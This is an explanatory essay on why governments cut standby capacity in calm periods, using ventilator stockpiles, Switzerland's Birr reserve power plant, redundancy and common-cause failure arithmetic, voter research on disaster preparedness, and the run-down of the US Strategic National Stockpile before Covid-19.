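# Why standby capacity is cut in calm periods, and whether human fallback for government AI would be cut too

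## What is standby capacity, and how much of it is worth paying for?

Standby capacity is the people, stock, plant or suppliers that a government or firm keeps beyond what ordinary demand needs, so that a function can continue through a shock. Examples include spare hospital beds, fuel reserves, a second factory that can make the same drug, and trained reservists. Standby capacity costs money every year, and many years can pass before anyone needs it.

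A ventilator in a warehouse and a power plant that sits idle until there is a shortage are both standby capacity. An influenza pandemic could bring more patients who need help breathing than hospitals have ventilators for, so the United States stores some centrally in its Strategic National Stockpile. The stockpile had about 4,400 in 2002 and added another 4,500 in 2009 and 2010, according to *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* (Huang, Araz and colleagues, 2017). The power plant, at Birr in northern Switzerland, has eight mobile gas turbines of about 30 megawatts each, which Swissgrid, the national grid operator, can call on if electricity runs short (Swissgrid, 2023).

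Standby capacity has a carrying cost, which is the yearly cost of the storage, replacement, maintenance, pay and training that keep it usable. The Swiss government put the total for the Birr reserve power plant at 470 million francs from March 2023 to spring 2026, according to the Swiss Times article *Reserve power plant Birr AG is ready to supply electricity again*. That is roughly 150 million francs a year, though the total may well include setting the plant up. *Reserve power plants as part of the Swiss electricity system*, by the energy company Axpo, explains that the usual choice is a plant that is cheap to build, even if it is expensive to operate, because it will seldom run.

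Birr is an extreme case, but ordinary grids also contain "peakers", plants that run mainly when demand is highest. GAO's *Electricity* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 999 fossil-fuelled peakers in 2021, which made up 19% of the country's generating capacity and produced 3.1% of its electricity. The advocacy group Clean Energy Group (2025), which defines peakers slightly differently, calculated that the average peaker produced the equivalent of 464 hours at full power in 2022, out of a possible 8,760.

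Power markets differ in how they pay for rarely used plants. An energy-only market pays generators only for the power they deliver, so a rarely used plant has to recover its costs in the few hours when prices are high. A capacity market also pays generators for promising to be available during shortages. Planners in both systems track the reserve margin, the percentage by which the generating capacity they expect to be available exceeds forecast peak demand. A grid with 115 gigawatts available and a forecast peak of 100 gigawatts has a reserve margin of 15%.

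The alternative to stockpiling goods is just-in-time supply, which means holding minimal stock and relying on frequent deliveries. A government that wants a reserve without running the warehouse can impose compulsory stock, goods that private firms must hold by law, usually with compensation. In the Nordic countries, much of this is part of total defence, the system in which civil authorities, firms and citizens prepare for war alongside the armed forces.

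Standby machines also need trained staff. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* recounts how New York State's task force on ventilators concluded that stockpiling more of them would not solve a severe shortage, because there would still be too few trained staff to operate them. Staff also lose skills they never practise, which specialists call skill fade. Human fallback capacity is the staff, skills, records and procedures that would let people take over a function that AI performs. It is also standby capacity that depends on trained people, but it has no stockpile to count.

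### Four kinds of duplication

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that one failure does not stop the function. The word covers several arrangements. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) classifies them for military planners by whether the units are identical or different, and by whether the owner needs only the best result among them or uses the output of all.

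| | Only the best result counts | All the output counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical units** | True redundancy (an identical backup): parallel channels in a military communications network | Expanded capacity (extra volume): US armoured divisions in the Second World War, which grew from 5 to 16 |
| **Different units** | Mission overlap (overlapping duties): nuclear bombers, submarine missiles and land-based missiles | Portfolio diversification (a different means to the same end): German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns |

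Stored ventilators are expanded capacity because each one treats one more patient. The Birr turbines also expand capacity, but they can burn liquid fuels as well as gas, so they add some diversification in case gas runs short. The calculation for a backup is how likely it is that at least one unit works, whereas for expanded capacity it is how many units are enough.

Overlapping duties can also protect against a partner who does not turn up. The US Marine Corps flies about 20 squadrons of its own attack aircraft, although the Air Force exists to do that job. Blanken and Lepore trace this to the Second World War and Korea, when Marines felt that other services had not given their ground troops priority. A hospital that counts on borrowing its neighbour's ventilators faces the same risk. But some duplication is wasteful. Blanken and Lepore give the example of Thor and Jupiter, two nearly identical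 missiles that the US Air Force and Army developed side by side in the 1950s.

*Redundancy as a Strategy in Disaster Response Systems*, a study of three large wildfires, divides the subject differently, into backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking. Cross-checking has no obvious place in the table, since having a second person check the work is useful on ordinary days too.

### What a second unit buys

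Suppose a unit fails 10% of the time when called on. If a second unit fails just as often, and independently, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Three fail together 0.1% of the time. Each added unit costs the same as the last and cuts the chance of total failure tenfold. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* summarises how the political scientist Martin Landau used this property to defend duplication in government. Without backups, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

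Each step in such a chain is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops the whole function. The Birr reserve power plant has eight turbines, but when a cable termination at the substation failed, the plant could deliver no power. Swissgrid chose to replace the whole 30-year-old cable instead of making a quick repair because supply was not at risk at the time, according to *Birr reserve power plant is not connected to the grid until the end of June* in The Swiss Times. Swissgrid said it could have made the repair within a few weeks in an emergency. That delay may be acceptable in a long winter shortage, but it would make the reserve useless in a sudden one.

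The tenfold gain holds only if failures of the main system and its backup are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event or shared fault that disables both. Rausand and Lundteigen's engineering lectures, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as a faulty part or a flood, from the coupling factor, which is whatever the units have in common that exposes them all to it. Coupling factors include shared design, software, location, maintenance staff and procedures.

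Engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures, called beta, affects every unit at once. With a 10% failure rate and a beta of 5%, the shared failure rate is 0.5% and the independent rate is 9.5%. The chance that two units fail together is then 0.095 × 0.095 + 0.005, or about 1.4%.

| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are common-cause |
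|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

The last column never falls below 0.5%, however many units the owner adds. Once the owner has three units, making them less alike helps more than buying another. A fourth identical unit lowers the figure from 0.59% to 0.51%, while cutting beta from 5% to 1% lowers it to about 0.2% with only three units.

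The 5% figure falls within the ranges produced by a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for control logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. They also report the complaint that its scores look somewhat arbitrary. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every unit, while a real one may spare a few. Some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complicated and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

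Still, in practice a shared cause can disable many plants at once. Utility Dive reported that 24% of the generating capacity of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, was unexpectedly offline at the peak of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and that gas plants accounted for about 70% of the unplanned outages. If hundreds of plants each failed independently 10% of the time, a quarter of them would almost never be out at once. In testimony on the grid, Goggin (2026) attributed such correlated outages to equipment failures, frozen gas wellheads and pipeline trouble. PJM now credits a simple gas turbine with only 67% of its rated capacity. A reserve margin that counts every plant at its full rating therefore overstates the real reserve.

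Different regions can need standby capacity at the same time, just as failures can happen at the same time. A shared store helps most when regions need it at different times. Huang and colleagues modeled where Texas should keep ventilators for a mild pandemic and placed only 12 of 272 in a central store, partly because influenza tends to peak across Texas at once and partly because they assumed that a fifth of centrally held machines would not reach patients effectively. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that extra units can even do harm if they encourage people to shirk or take more risk.

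### When a unit is worth its cost

Blanken and Lepore give a test for whether a backup is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that a unit works, V the value of getting the job done and C the cost of fielding a unit. One unit has an expected payoff of pV − C. Two independent units, either of which can do the job alone, have an expected payoff of (2 − p)pV − 2C. The second payoff is larger if (1 − p)pV is greater than C. This means the backup is worth its cost if the chance that the first unit fails and the second works, times the value of success, is greater than the cost of the second unit.

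If p is 90% and V is 1,000, it is worth paying up to 90 for the first backup but only 9 for the second. A backup that never failed at the same time as the first unit would be worth 100. If the units are identical and 5% of their failures have a common cause, as in the table, the first and second backups are worth about 86 and 8.

By the same reasoning, a unit held for rare events is worth keeping if the yearly chance of needing it, times the loss it would avoid, exceeds its yearly cost. If a unit costs 1 a year to keep and saves 200 in a crisis that comes once a century, it is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2 a year, twice its cost. If it would work only half the time when called on, it is worth 1 a year and just breaks even. This rule treats a loss of 200 once a century as equal to a loss of 2 every year. A country that could not easily absorb the large loss should be willing to pay more than 2 a year,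 much as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

That settles whether to keep one unit. For how many, the standard tool is the newsvendor problem. The economist Francis Edgeworth formulated it in 1888 for a bank choosing its reserves, according to the online tutorial *Newsvendor problem*, and the newspaper version came later. A vendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each unsold paper costs the vendor something (the overage cost) and each customer sent away costs a lost profit (the underage cost). The rule, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* derives it, is to keep adding stock until the chance of running out falls to

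overage cost ÷ (overage cost + underage cost).

One of its examples is a shop that buys a Christmas ornament for $55, sells it for $80 and sells leftovers for $40. The shop loses $15 on each leftover (the overage cost) and misses $25 of profit on each ornament it is short (the underage cost), so an extra ornament is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%. The seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling and the eighth has a 25% chance, so the shop should order seven.

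In the once-a-century example, a standby unit costs 1 a year and saves 200 if it is needed, so it is worth holding if the chance of needing it is at least 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5% a year. Since a crisis comes in only 1% of years, a planner following this rule should hold enough for the median crisis, and the stock will run out in half of crises. A shortage in a crisis therefore does not by itself prove that the reserve was too small. If each unit would save 2,000 instead, the planner should hold enough for 95% of crises.

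### The probability nobody can measure well

This reasoning takes the chance of a crisis as given, but nobody has a good figure for rare events. A country has a 36% chance of going 50 years without a crisis if the true rate is once in 50 years, 61% if it is once a century and 78% if it is once in two centuries. Fifty years without a crisis is therefore reasonably consistent with all three rates, but the unit that costs 1 a year is worth 4 at the first rate, 2 at the second and 1 at the third.

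The severity of the crisis is just as hard to predict. Huang and colleagues used Texas hospital records from the 2009 influenza pandemic to estimate how many patients would need a ventilator in the worst week of a pandemic, then calculated the smallest stock that would leave an expected five or fewer patients without one. Texas would need 272 machines for a mild pandemic like that of 2009, 1,172 for a moderate one like those of 1957 and 1968, and 15,697 for a severe one like that of 1918. It had 3,730 in 2009, about three times the number for the moderate case and less than a quarter of the number for the severe one. The method limits unmet need within each scenario but does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the state cannot use it alone to decide which of the three to buy for.

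One response is to plan for the worse case. *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic*, a 2009 guide for hospitals and communities, recommends this, arguing that it is better to be overprepared than underprepared, but acknowledges that some will find it too expensive. Under the newsvendor rule, this advice is sound only when being one unit short is far worse than having one idle. That is plausible for ventilators but much less so for office printers.

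Electricity is a current example of this disagreement. In 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered six power plants to postpone their planned retirements. *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) found that two of them generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026 and another went offline for repairs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates that keeping the plants running costs about $550 million a year, but some of the units did run when the grid was tight and may have helped (Howland, *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, 2026). The idle quarter is weak evidence for or against the policy, because a plant held for emergencies should be idle most of the time. The plant under repair is clearer evidence against it, because a reserve that cannot start is worth nothing, however likely an emergency is.

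Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court found the operating licence for the Birr reserve power plant unlawful, partly because it was not clear what other options the government had considered, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss court rules reserve power plant licence invalid*. The government has kept buying reserves. In May 2025 it awarded contracts for 583 megawatts of new plant, more than twice Birr's capacity, to be ready in 2030 at the earliest, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's page *Reserve power plants*.

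## Why does standby capacity look like waste in calm periods?

A standby unit that costs 1 a year and saves 200 in a once-a-century crisis is worth twice its cost, but in 99 years out of 100 the accounts show only the cost. Several pressures then push people to cut it. The evidence is stronger for some of these pressures than for others, and some would exist even if everyone understood the arithmetic.

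### The odds facing an official

If crises come once a century on average, an official who cuts the reserve and stays in office for five years has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of leaving before a crisis exposes the cut.

Even an official with a five-year term would keep the unit if they personally bore the whole loss, because over that time it costs 5 and avoids an expected loss of 10. The choice depends on how much of the loss the official bears. Suppose the official gets full credit for saving 1 a year but would suffer only the equivalent of a tenth of the loss, through lost votes or a damaged career. The expected penalty for cutting is then 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 a year, a fifth of the saving. In this example, the official gains from cutting whenever their share of the loss is below half. That share probably shrinks as disasters get larger, because an official can lose office only once.

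Stock that keeps for several years further improves the official's odds. If supplies last five years and the official stops replacing them, the savings start at once, but the shelves do not run empty until the official's term is over.

All this assumes that nobody rewards the official for keeping the reserve in calm years. Voters could, and political scientists have tested whether they do.

### Do voters reward preparation?

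Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They divided federal disaster spending into relief and preparedness. Relief comes after a disaster and is mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who have lost crops. Preparedness spending comes before a disaster and includes flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. For each county, they totaled both kinds of spending over the three years before an election, then matched the totals with local disaster damage and the vote share of the president's party.

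Flood-prone counties differ from other counties in many ways. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the national economy. They could then test whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after unusually high spending there.

The incumbent party's vote share rose after relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of its 95% range is only about 15% of the estimate for relief, so any reward for preparedness was small and noisy data alone do not explain the difference.

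Federal spending moved towards the kind that won votes:

| Election | Relief per person, previous three years | Preparedness per person, previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures are in 2008 dollars and leave out a firefighting grant programme that grew sharply after the September 11 attacks. With those grants included, preparedness spending in 2004 was $3.55. Vote-seeking is one possible explanation for the trend. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the trend arose partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

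Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country lost by this. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the extra 1%, about $6.7 million, avoided about $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Some of the benefit continues into later cycles, and after allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% a year for interest, they put the total at about $15 per dollar.

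The $15 estimate is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably be worth less because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.

A bigger problem for standby capacity is that when Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training emergency crews, they found no significant effect on damage. The savings came from other preparedness spending, such as flood works. Trained crews may save lives, which a measure of damage to property and crops does not count, but the $15 figure should not be applied to stockpiles or reserve staff.

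They then tested several explanations for why preparedness spending won no votes. Confusion over which president to credit did not seem to be the reason, because voters gave no more reward to projects that began and ended within one term. Failure to notice smaller projects did not seem to be the reason either, because large projects also won no votes. Voters also did not respond mainly to spending in the final year before an election. There was some support for the explanation that people reward money paid to them. Relief paid to individuals won votes, but relief paid to governments for work such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness in that form.

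### What voters say when someone asks them

Election returns don't show whether voters dislike preparedness or have never heard about it. Surveys can separate the two, but the interviewer gives respondents information that voters may not otherwise have.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. A randomly chosen group first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave about $5 million more to preparation than people who had not read this, who averaged $44.4 million. The increase is modest for so large a claimed saving. Respondents who had lived through a disaster gave no more to preparation than the rest, but more patient people gave slightly more.

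Price also affected support. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million and randomly set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was about 63 on a 100-point scale at $14 million and only about 5 points higher at $2 million.

*Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) reports two online experiments on public health preparedness with more than 3,400 respondents. Information about how well preparedness works raised support for it, even among people who had thought public health programmes were ineffective. The results suggest that some indifference to preparedness comes from not knowing what it achieves.

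Other researchers doubt that the public cares little about preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found Americans equally interested in preparedness and relief. When told what their state spent on each, the average respondent wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. This is weak evidence of priorities, because respondents could ask for more of both without giving anything up.

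*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey that told 2,932 American adults that more spending might require higher taxes, then asked whether government should put prevention or relief first. Prevention led relief by 69% to 20%, and kept its lead after respondents had read ten reasons for favouring relief. About 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words before the survey had mentioned it, nearly as many as brought up relief (33%). This makes it less likely that they were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A smaller survey in 2023, after attention to Covid-19 had faded, also found that people put prevention first.

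They then described a governor seeking re-election who either had or had not raised spending on prevention, and ran the same comparison for relief. The governor paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising prevention spending brought the governor 3.3 times as much additional support as raising relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

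Supporting a hypothetical governor is easy, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with about 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With only eleven referendums, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the votes came soon after disasters. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians passed a $4.1 billion flood-control bond with 64% of the vote.

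These results and those of Healy and Malhotra can both be right. The survey told respondents what the imaginary governor had spent. Gilens and colleagues limit their claim to cases where prevention and relief are equally visible, which is rare in real elections. Journalists cover floods and the relief payments that follow, but few visit a stocked warehouse. If voters value preparation but rarely learn who paid for it, an official still gains no votes by keeping a reserve and loses none by cutting it.

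In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact made disaster preparation visible by giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involving local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the Democrats in participating counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained the gap. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage there.

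Officials may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues, citing a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, report that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention. A policy brief on that study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators remain more willing to spend on relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if it has bipartisan support, if they explain why it is necessary, and if it is not wasteful. It will be hard to persuade people that a reserve unused for twenty years meets the last condition.

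### Scoring a reserve by how much it is used

Auditors and managers need something to measure, and use is easy to measure. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year with one team that costs $1 million, or $100 a case. A standby team of the same size raises the cost to $200 a case. Whoever removes the standby team can report that the office has halved its cost per case, and can repeat the claim every year until a crisis. The average American peaker plant also looks like a failure by this measure, because it produces about 5% of the electricity it could.

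Public administration has traditionally treated duplicated functions as wasteful, according to *Redundancy in Public Transit*. The study set out to test that view against the claim that duplication makes programmes more reliable.

Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a flight on which the pilot had trouble with the rudder and landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is highly redundant. A designer who removed every part the aircraft did not need on a normal day would produce a cheaper aircraft that could not survive a fault.

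Landau also argued, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces, that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors. Suppose one clerk decides yes-or-no cases and is wrong 10% of the time. Nobody can tell which decisions are wrong. If a second, equally good clerk decides the same cases independently, the two disagree 18% of the time, and the office can check those cases. Both are wrong, and the error goes unnoticed, in only 1% of cases. An office that removes the second clerk to save money also loses its means of finding the errors that result. Landau called such economies false because managers make them as if they knew things they do not.

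The argument applies better to some standby capacity than to the rest. A second clerk who reviews live cases finds errors every day, but an idle backup generator can be justified only by its use in a rare crisis.

Auditors are sometimes right about duplication. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political superior who decides how many agencies to give a task. Unlike Landau's airliner parts, the agencies in this model have policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Using several agencies can help the superior when none of them shares the superior's aims. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and the superior may not need it if he or she can take the task away from an agency that misbehaves.

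Several agencies can even do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others. In a simpler example than Ting's, suppose an agency values a finished job at 10, whoever does it, and has to spend 4 to do it. A single agency does the job, because 10 is more than 4. Now suppose there are two such agencies, and neither knows what the other will do. The stable outcome is that each acts 60% of the time, because acting brings 10 − 4 = 6 and waiting brings 0.6 × 10 = 6, so neither gains by changing. Both wait 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and the job goes undone. Adding a second agency has made failure more likely, whereas independent machines provide a tenfold gain.

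Duplicate agencies with daily work can survive a good deal of criticism because they have clients and staff who will defend them. Some critics blamed overlapping regulators for contributing to the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress responded in 2010 by adding new agencies to the existing ones. Idle stock usually has no such defenders, so judging reserves by how much they are used may do the most harm when the case for keeping them rests entirely on rare events.

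### Paying for someone else's safety

A reserve may be worth its cost to society but not to whoever has to pay for it. Suppose a standby unit costs 1 a year and saves ten towns a total of 200 once a century, split equally among them. The saving averages 2 a year, or 0.2 for each town, so no town will buy the unit alone, although it is worth buying for the ten together. They could split the bill, but each town does best if the other nine pay.

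Disaster relief can have a similar effect. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, federal relief came to 11 cents for every dollar of damage before the 1988 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election. Suppose a town expects relief at those rates and is considering the same unit. At the 1988 rate, it keeps 89% of the avoided loss, worth 1.78 a year, and the unit is a good buy. At the 2004 rate, it keeps 41%, worth 0.83 a year, and does better to save its money and rely on federal relief. This is an illustration, since relief varies widely from place to place, but the effect does not depend on anyone being foolish. Power investors are reluctant to prepare for rare freezes for the same reason, that whoever pays gets only part of the benefit. This also weakens the case for a reliable drug factory when buyers cannot see its reliability.

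There is little direct evidence that this causes cuts. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward payments to individuals and ignore shared benefits, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not study the towns or firms that decide whether to keep a reserve.

### Reading calm as safety

Quiet years are some evidence that crises are rare. Suppose a planner starts out thinking that crises are equally likely to come once in 50, 100 or 200 years, which makes the standby unit worth 2.33 a year on average. Five quiet years make the lower rates slightly more likely, and the unit's value falls to 2.29. After fifty quiet years it falls to 1.97, about 15% below the starting value. That might justify trimming a large reserve, but the unit is still worth more than its cost of 1.

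Fifty quiet years are not enough evidence to conclude that a danger has passed. It is also a mistake to treat quiet years after a cut as proof that the cut was safe. Emptying a warehouse of medical supplies does not make a pandemic more likely to begin, so a year without a pandemic is no evidence about whether the warehouse needed to be full. A manager under pressure to save money may still take the quiet as a reason to cut again. If the reserve is cut by 5% a year and nothing goes wrong after any single cut, about 60% of it is left after ten years, possibly without anyone deciding that 60% was enough.

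Close calls are ambiguous in a similar way. If a grid gets through a cold night on its last available plant, one manager may conclude that the reserve was sufficient and another that the grid was one breakdown away from a blackout.

Healy and Malhotra use New Orleans as an example of fading concern. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the fall because the first figure counts two choices and the second only one. Some residents may also have turned to other concerns because repairs were under way.

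The levees are better evidence. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a larger flood protection programme for New Orleans, due for completion in 1978. Officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived in 2005. The delays show that urgency faded, but not why. Officials may have thought the danger had passed, or they may have known it had not but expected to leave office before the next flood.

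### Which cuts require a mistake?

An official with a short term can have reason to cut standby capacity even while knowing its value, if the official would bear only a small part of the resulting loss. A town or firm can likewise have reason not to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. One vote almost never decides an election, so few voters have reason to find out how full the national stockpile is, and officials who know this will expect little credit for filling it. Better information about the value of reserves would not remove these pressures, because the people who respond to them may already know it. Changing who pays for reserves, or who takes the blame when they run short, might remove them.

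Some of the reasons standby capacity looks like waste are mistakes. People take a quiet record as proof of safety, legislators underestimate their constituents' interest in prevention, and voters underestimate what preparation achieves. Better information can help, and studies by Bechtel and Mannino and by Weller and Jamieson have shown that it changes opinion, at least in surveys.

Judging a standby team by how much it is used can lead to cuts because of incentives or by mistake. A manager whose pay depends on unit cost acts rationally in cutting the team, even if they know the figure ignores crises. A minister who believes the figure captures the team's whole value is making a mistake. Some reserves are worth less than they cost, so a cut alone does not show whether incentives, a mistake or sound judgment led to it.

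## How did medical stockpiles run down between epidemics?

In 2009, the US Strategic National Stockpile sent out at least 85 million protective masks to help hospitals through an influenza pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile had about 12 million to send. A tight yearly budget and a rule about how to spend it explain much more of this gap than ignorance does, because officials had heard repeatedly that masks would run short.

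### The American stockpile after 2009

The fullest account is a 2023 audit by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*. The stockpile began in 1998 as a store of medicines for chemical or biological attacks, with a budget of about $51 million a year. Congress widened its mission after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the stockpile later added supplies for influenza pandemics and hurricanes.

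The masks that ran short were N95 respirators, which fit tightly and block most airborne particles. Reports differ on how many the stockpile released in 2009. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* gives 85 million. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives a total of about 98 million, with more than 39 million released first and another 59.5 million later.

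Congress had paid for this equipment with emergency money it approved in 2007 and 2009. In mid-2009 the manufacturers' trade group, whose members sold masks, urged the government to restock immediately. An association of state health officials, which had no financial interest in mask sales, gave the same advice in 2010.

Money for restocking would have had to come out of the yearly budget, which was about $600 million and fell overall between 2010 and 2017, while the stockpile's obligations grew. Another part of the health department, BARDA, pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox, and makes the first purchase. The stockpile must then store these products and replace them when they expire, so each new product adds to its costs.

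Until October 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Stockpile officials told the auditors that they could not ask for more money without taking it from other CDC programmes.

A committee of federal agencies advises on what to buy for the stockpile. Its plan for 2017 and 2018 listed contracts for anthrax, smallpox, influenza, and chemical and radiological threats, but none specifically for protective equipment, and gloves appeared only among miscellaneous supplies. The committee last reviewed the stockpile in 2016 and did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while the health department's preparedness office reorganised.

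The auditors treat this lapse as one cause of the shortage. It was probably a minor one, because the committee had not put masks on its list even when it was still meeting. Greg Burel, a former director of the stockpile, testified that the committee had recommended against buying products such as masks because money was short.

In August 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise in which federal agencies and states responded to an imaginary pandemic of a new avian influenza. It showed that factories worldwide could not make enough protective equipment, that other countries would keep their supplies for their own citizens, and that the United States made too little to restock by itself. The report came out in January 2020, the month of the first American Covid-19 cases.

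Agencies had no time to act on the January report, as the auditors concluded, but official reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak had already stressed the need for domestic factories.

Another of the auditors' explanations was that planners had concentrated on deliberate attacks and influenza. This helps explain why the stockpile had few tests, since planners expected to recognise influenza patients by their symptoms. It does not explain the lack of masks, because the exercise that predicted a mask shortage was about influenza.

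Between 11 and 24 March 2020, the stockpile sent out 90% of its pandemic supplies in three shipments, including about 12 million N95s, 30 million other masks and 16 million pairs of gloves. The N95s and other masks together came to little more than 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the government had estimated the country would need in a severe pandemic. Another 5 million N95s in the warehouses had expired. The auditors found no serious fault with the distribution itself, which followed the established procedures.

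### Buying only what the market does not sell

Officials did not have enough money to stock everything, so they gave priority to products that nobody could buy commercially. Governments are almost the only buyers of smallpox vaccine, so a country that has not stored any cannot count on finding it in an emergency. Hospitals buy masks every day, so officials expected to find more when they needed them.

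That reasoning works for a local disaster. If an emergency strikes a state with 2% of the country's hospitals, and they use masks ten times as fast as usual, national demand rises by 18%, which distributors may be able to cover from stock. If hospitals everywhere use masks that fast, national demand is ten times as high, and no supplier is ready for that. In 2020 the disease also cut production, because it first spread in China, where many of the masks were made, so the market was a poor backup for the stockpile.

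Nicole Lurie, who led the health department's preparedness office from 2009 to 2017, defended the policy. She told CBS News that the plan included quickly checking the country's mask supplies and increasing orders at the first sign of need. For Covid-19, she said, that meant late December or early January, but the orders did not come. According to a 2016 government plan, a similar approach had worked during the Ebola outbreak, but few American hospitals needed Ebola equipment at the same time. Earlier orders in 2020 would probably have helped, though Crimson Contagion suggests that foreign suppliers would soon have stopped exporting.

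A stock of N95s would also have competed with products that could save many lives after an attack. In late 2019, officials added $170 million of smallpox vaccine and $169 million of anthrax drugs. The fact that a pandemic came first doesn't prove this was the wrong choice. The mistake was to treat the commercial supply of N95s as nearly certain in a pandemic, when demand would exhaust it.

Most hospitals also relied on just-in-time supply, as did the manufacturers they bought from. A hospital with two weeks of masks runs out in about a day and a half if it uses them ten times as fast. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, states had no stockpiles of their own. Hospitals expected help from the states, the states expected help from the federal government, and the federal government expected to buy from the same factories as the hospitals.

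When deliveries failed, hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores, car body suppliers and beauty salons. States bid against one another and against the federal government. In a March 2020 survey of 213 mayors, most said their cities did not have, and could not get, enough equipment.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, amid alarm over avian influenza, California bought the kind of state reserve that was missing in 2020. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration spent $166.5 million on emergency medical supplies, according to ABC7 News. The reserve included 50 million N95s, 2,400 portable ventilators and equipment for 21,000 extra beds, according to an investigation that CalMatters quoted in 2020. The state also had three mobile hospitals of 200 beds each, which cost about $18 million.

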